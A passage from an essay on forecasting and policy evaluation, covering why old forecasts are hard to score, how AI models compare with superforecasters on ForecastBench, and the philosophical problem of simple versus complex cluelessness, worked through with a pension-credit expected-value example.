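Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019, explains why older forecasts provide little evidence. Many are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But forecasters seldom said how confident they were, which makes a near miss hard to judge. They also didn't usually record what a simple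 continuation of the trend would have predicted, so a correct forecast may only have been an easy one. In many cases nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

Anyone who drafts a policy today could avoid most of these faults by including forecasts with probabilities and dates. The pension reform might have had to include the probability that contractors would make up more than 12 percent of workers after three years. A wrong forecast would have exposed the exemption's main fault well before the fund ran short.

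Judging a policy is even harder than forecasting an event. People could check their forecasts of whether Pakistan would test a nuclear weapon when it did so in 1998. But even 25 years after a country adopts a reform, nobody can directly score a forecast of the reform's effect, because nobody can observe that country without it.

### How far ahead AI forecasts have been tested

AI systems are already good at short-range forecasting. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still led ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test. Their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute's trend line suggested that AI would match them around November 2026, though with a wide margin of error. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5, so the best may well match superforecasters on such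 questions by now.

Those questions mostly concern the following days and months. ForecastBench also collects forecasts for up to ten years ahead, but it started in July 2024, so by December 2026 none of its forecasts could be more than 29 months old. A model released in the autumn of 2026 has had only weeks or months to be proved right or wrong. Its 25-year forecasts can't be scored until 2051, when the model will be long obsolete.

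Researchers could instead test a model on past events, for example by asking which borders would change after 1997. But a current model was trained on texts that describe what happened, so it may be recalling the answer rather than forecasting it. Researchers could make the test fair by training a new model only on texts written before 1997. That model would have far less training data, however, and its score would not show how well a current model can predict the 2040s.

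Accurate forecasts over months are some evidence that forecasts over years will be accurate too. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy faded more slowly on the subject where specialists already had a short-run advantage. If AI systems turn out to be much better than people at predicting, for example, how employers respond to a tax within a year, their longer-range forecasts on that subject deserve more weight than a committee's guess.

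### When nobody can say which way the effects go

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that people can foresee only a tiny part of the effects of their acts. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, unable to know that Hitler will be one of her distant descendants. Lenman argues that almost every choice has unforeseeable effects like this, because small acts change who meets whom and therefore who is born. He takes this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences.

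Lenman rejects the common reply that the unknown effects cancel out. According to this reply, sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one, so the bandit could consider only the life in front of him. Lenman argues that having no evidence either way is not the same as having evidence that the chances are equal.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts the reply in some cases but not others. If parliament votes on the pension reform on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday, different people will meet and different children will be born. Nobody has any reason to think one set of children will be better for the world than the other, so the expected value of this effect is zero and parliament can ignore it. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

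Complex cluelessness arises when the evidence supports opposite conclusions and nobody knows how to weigh it. Greaves's example is giving to charities that save lives in poor countries. Saving lives may affect the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. More generous pension credits for raising children could pose the same problem. They might encourage people to have children, who would pay into the pension fund decades later. They might also keep parents out of paid work, which would shrink the fund and leave some of those parents poorer.

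Imagine that the credits will bring a certain benefit of $1 billion soon, and later either a gain or a loss of $10 billion. If p is the probability of the later gain, the expected total in billions of dollars is

1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9.

With simple cluelessness, p is 0.5, so the later effects cancel and the credits are worth $1 billion. With complex cluelessness, reasonable people might defend any value of p from 0.3 to 0.7. The total then ranges from a loss of $3 billion to a gain of $5 billion, so the sure benefit is no longer enough to show that the credits are worthwhile.

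Some philosophers answer that a decision-maker should pick a best estimate of p anyway and act on it. A parliament has to vote one way or the other, and someone who chooses 0.5 will vote for the credits. But choosing 0.5 is close to arbitrary, and choosing 0.44 instead would reverse the vote.

Research can sometimes narrow the range of estimates. If studies of similar credits elsewhere narrowed p to between 0.45 and 0.55, the total would lie between zero and $2 billion, and parliament could adopt the credits without expecting a loss. An AI system that read every such study might narrow the range faster than people could, but it might also widen the range by finding a large effect that nobody had thought to include.
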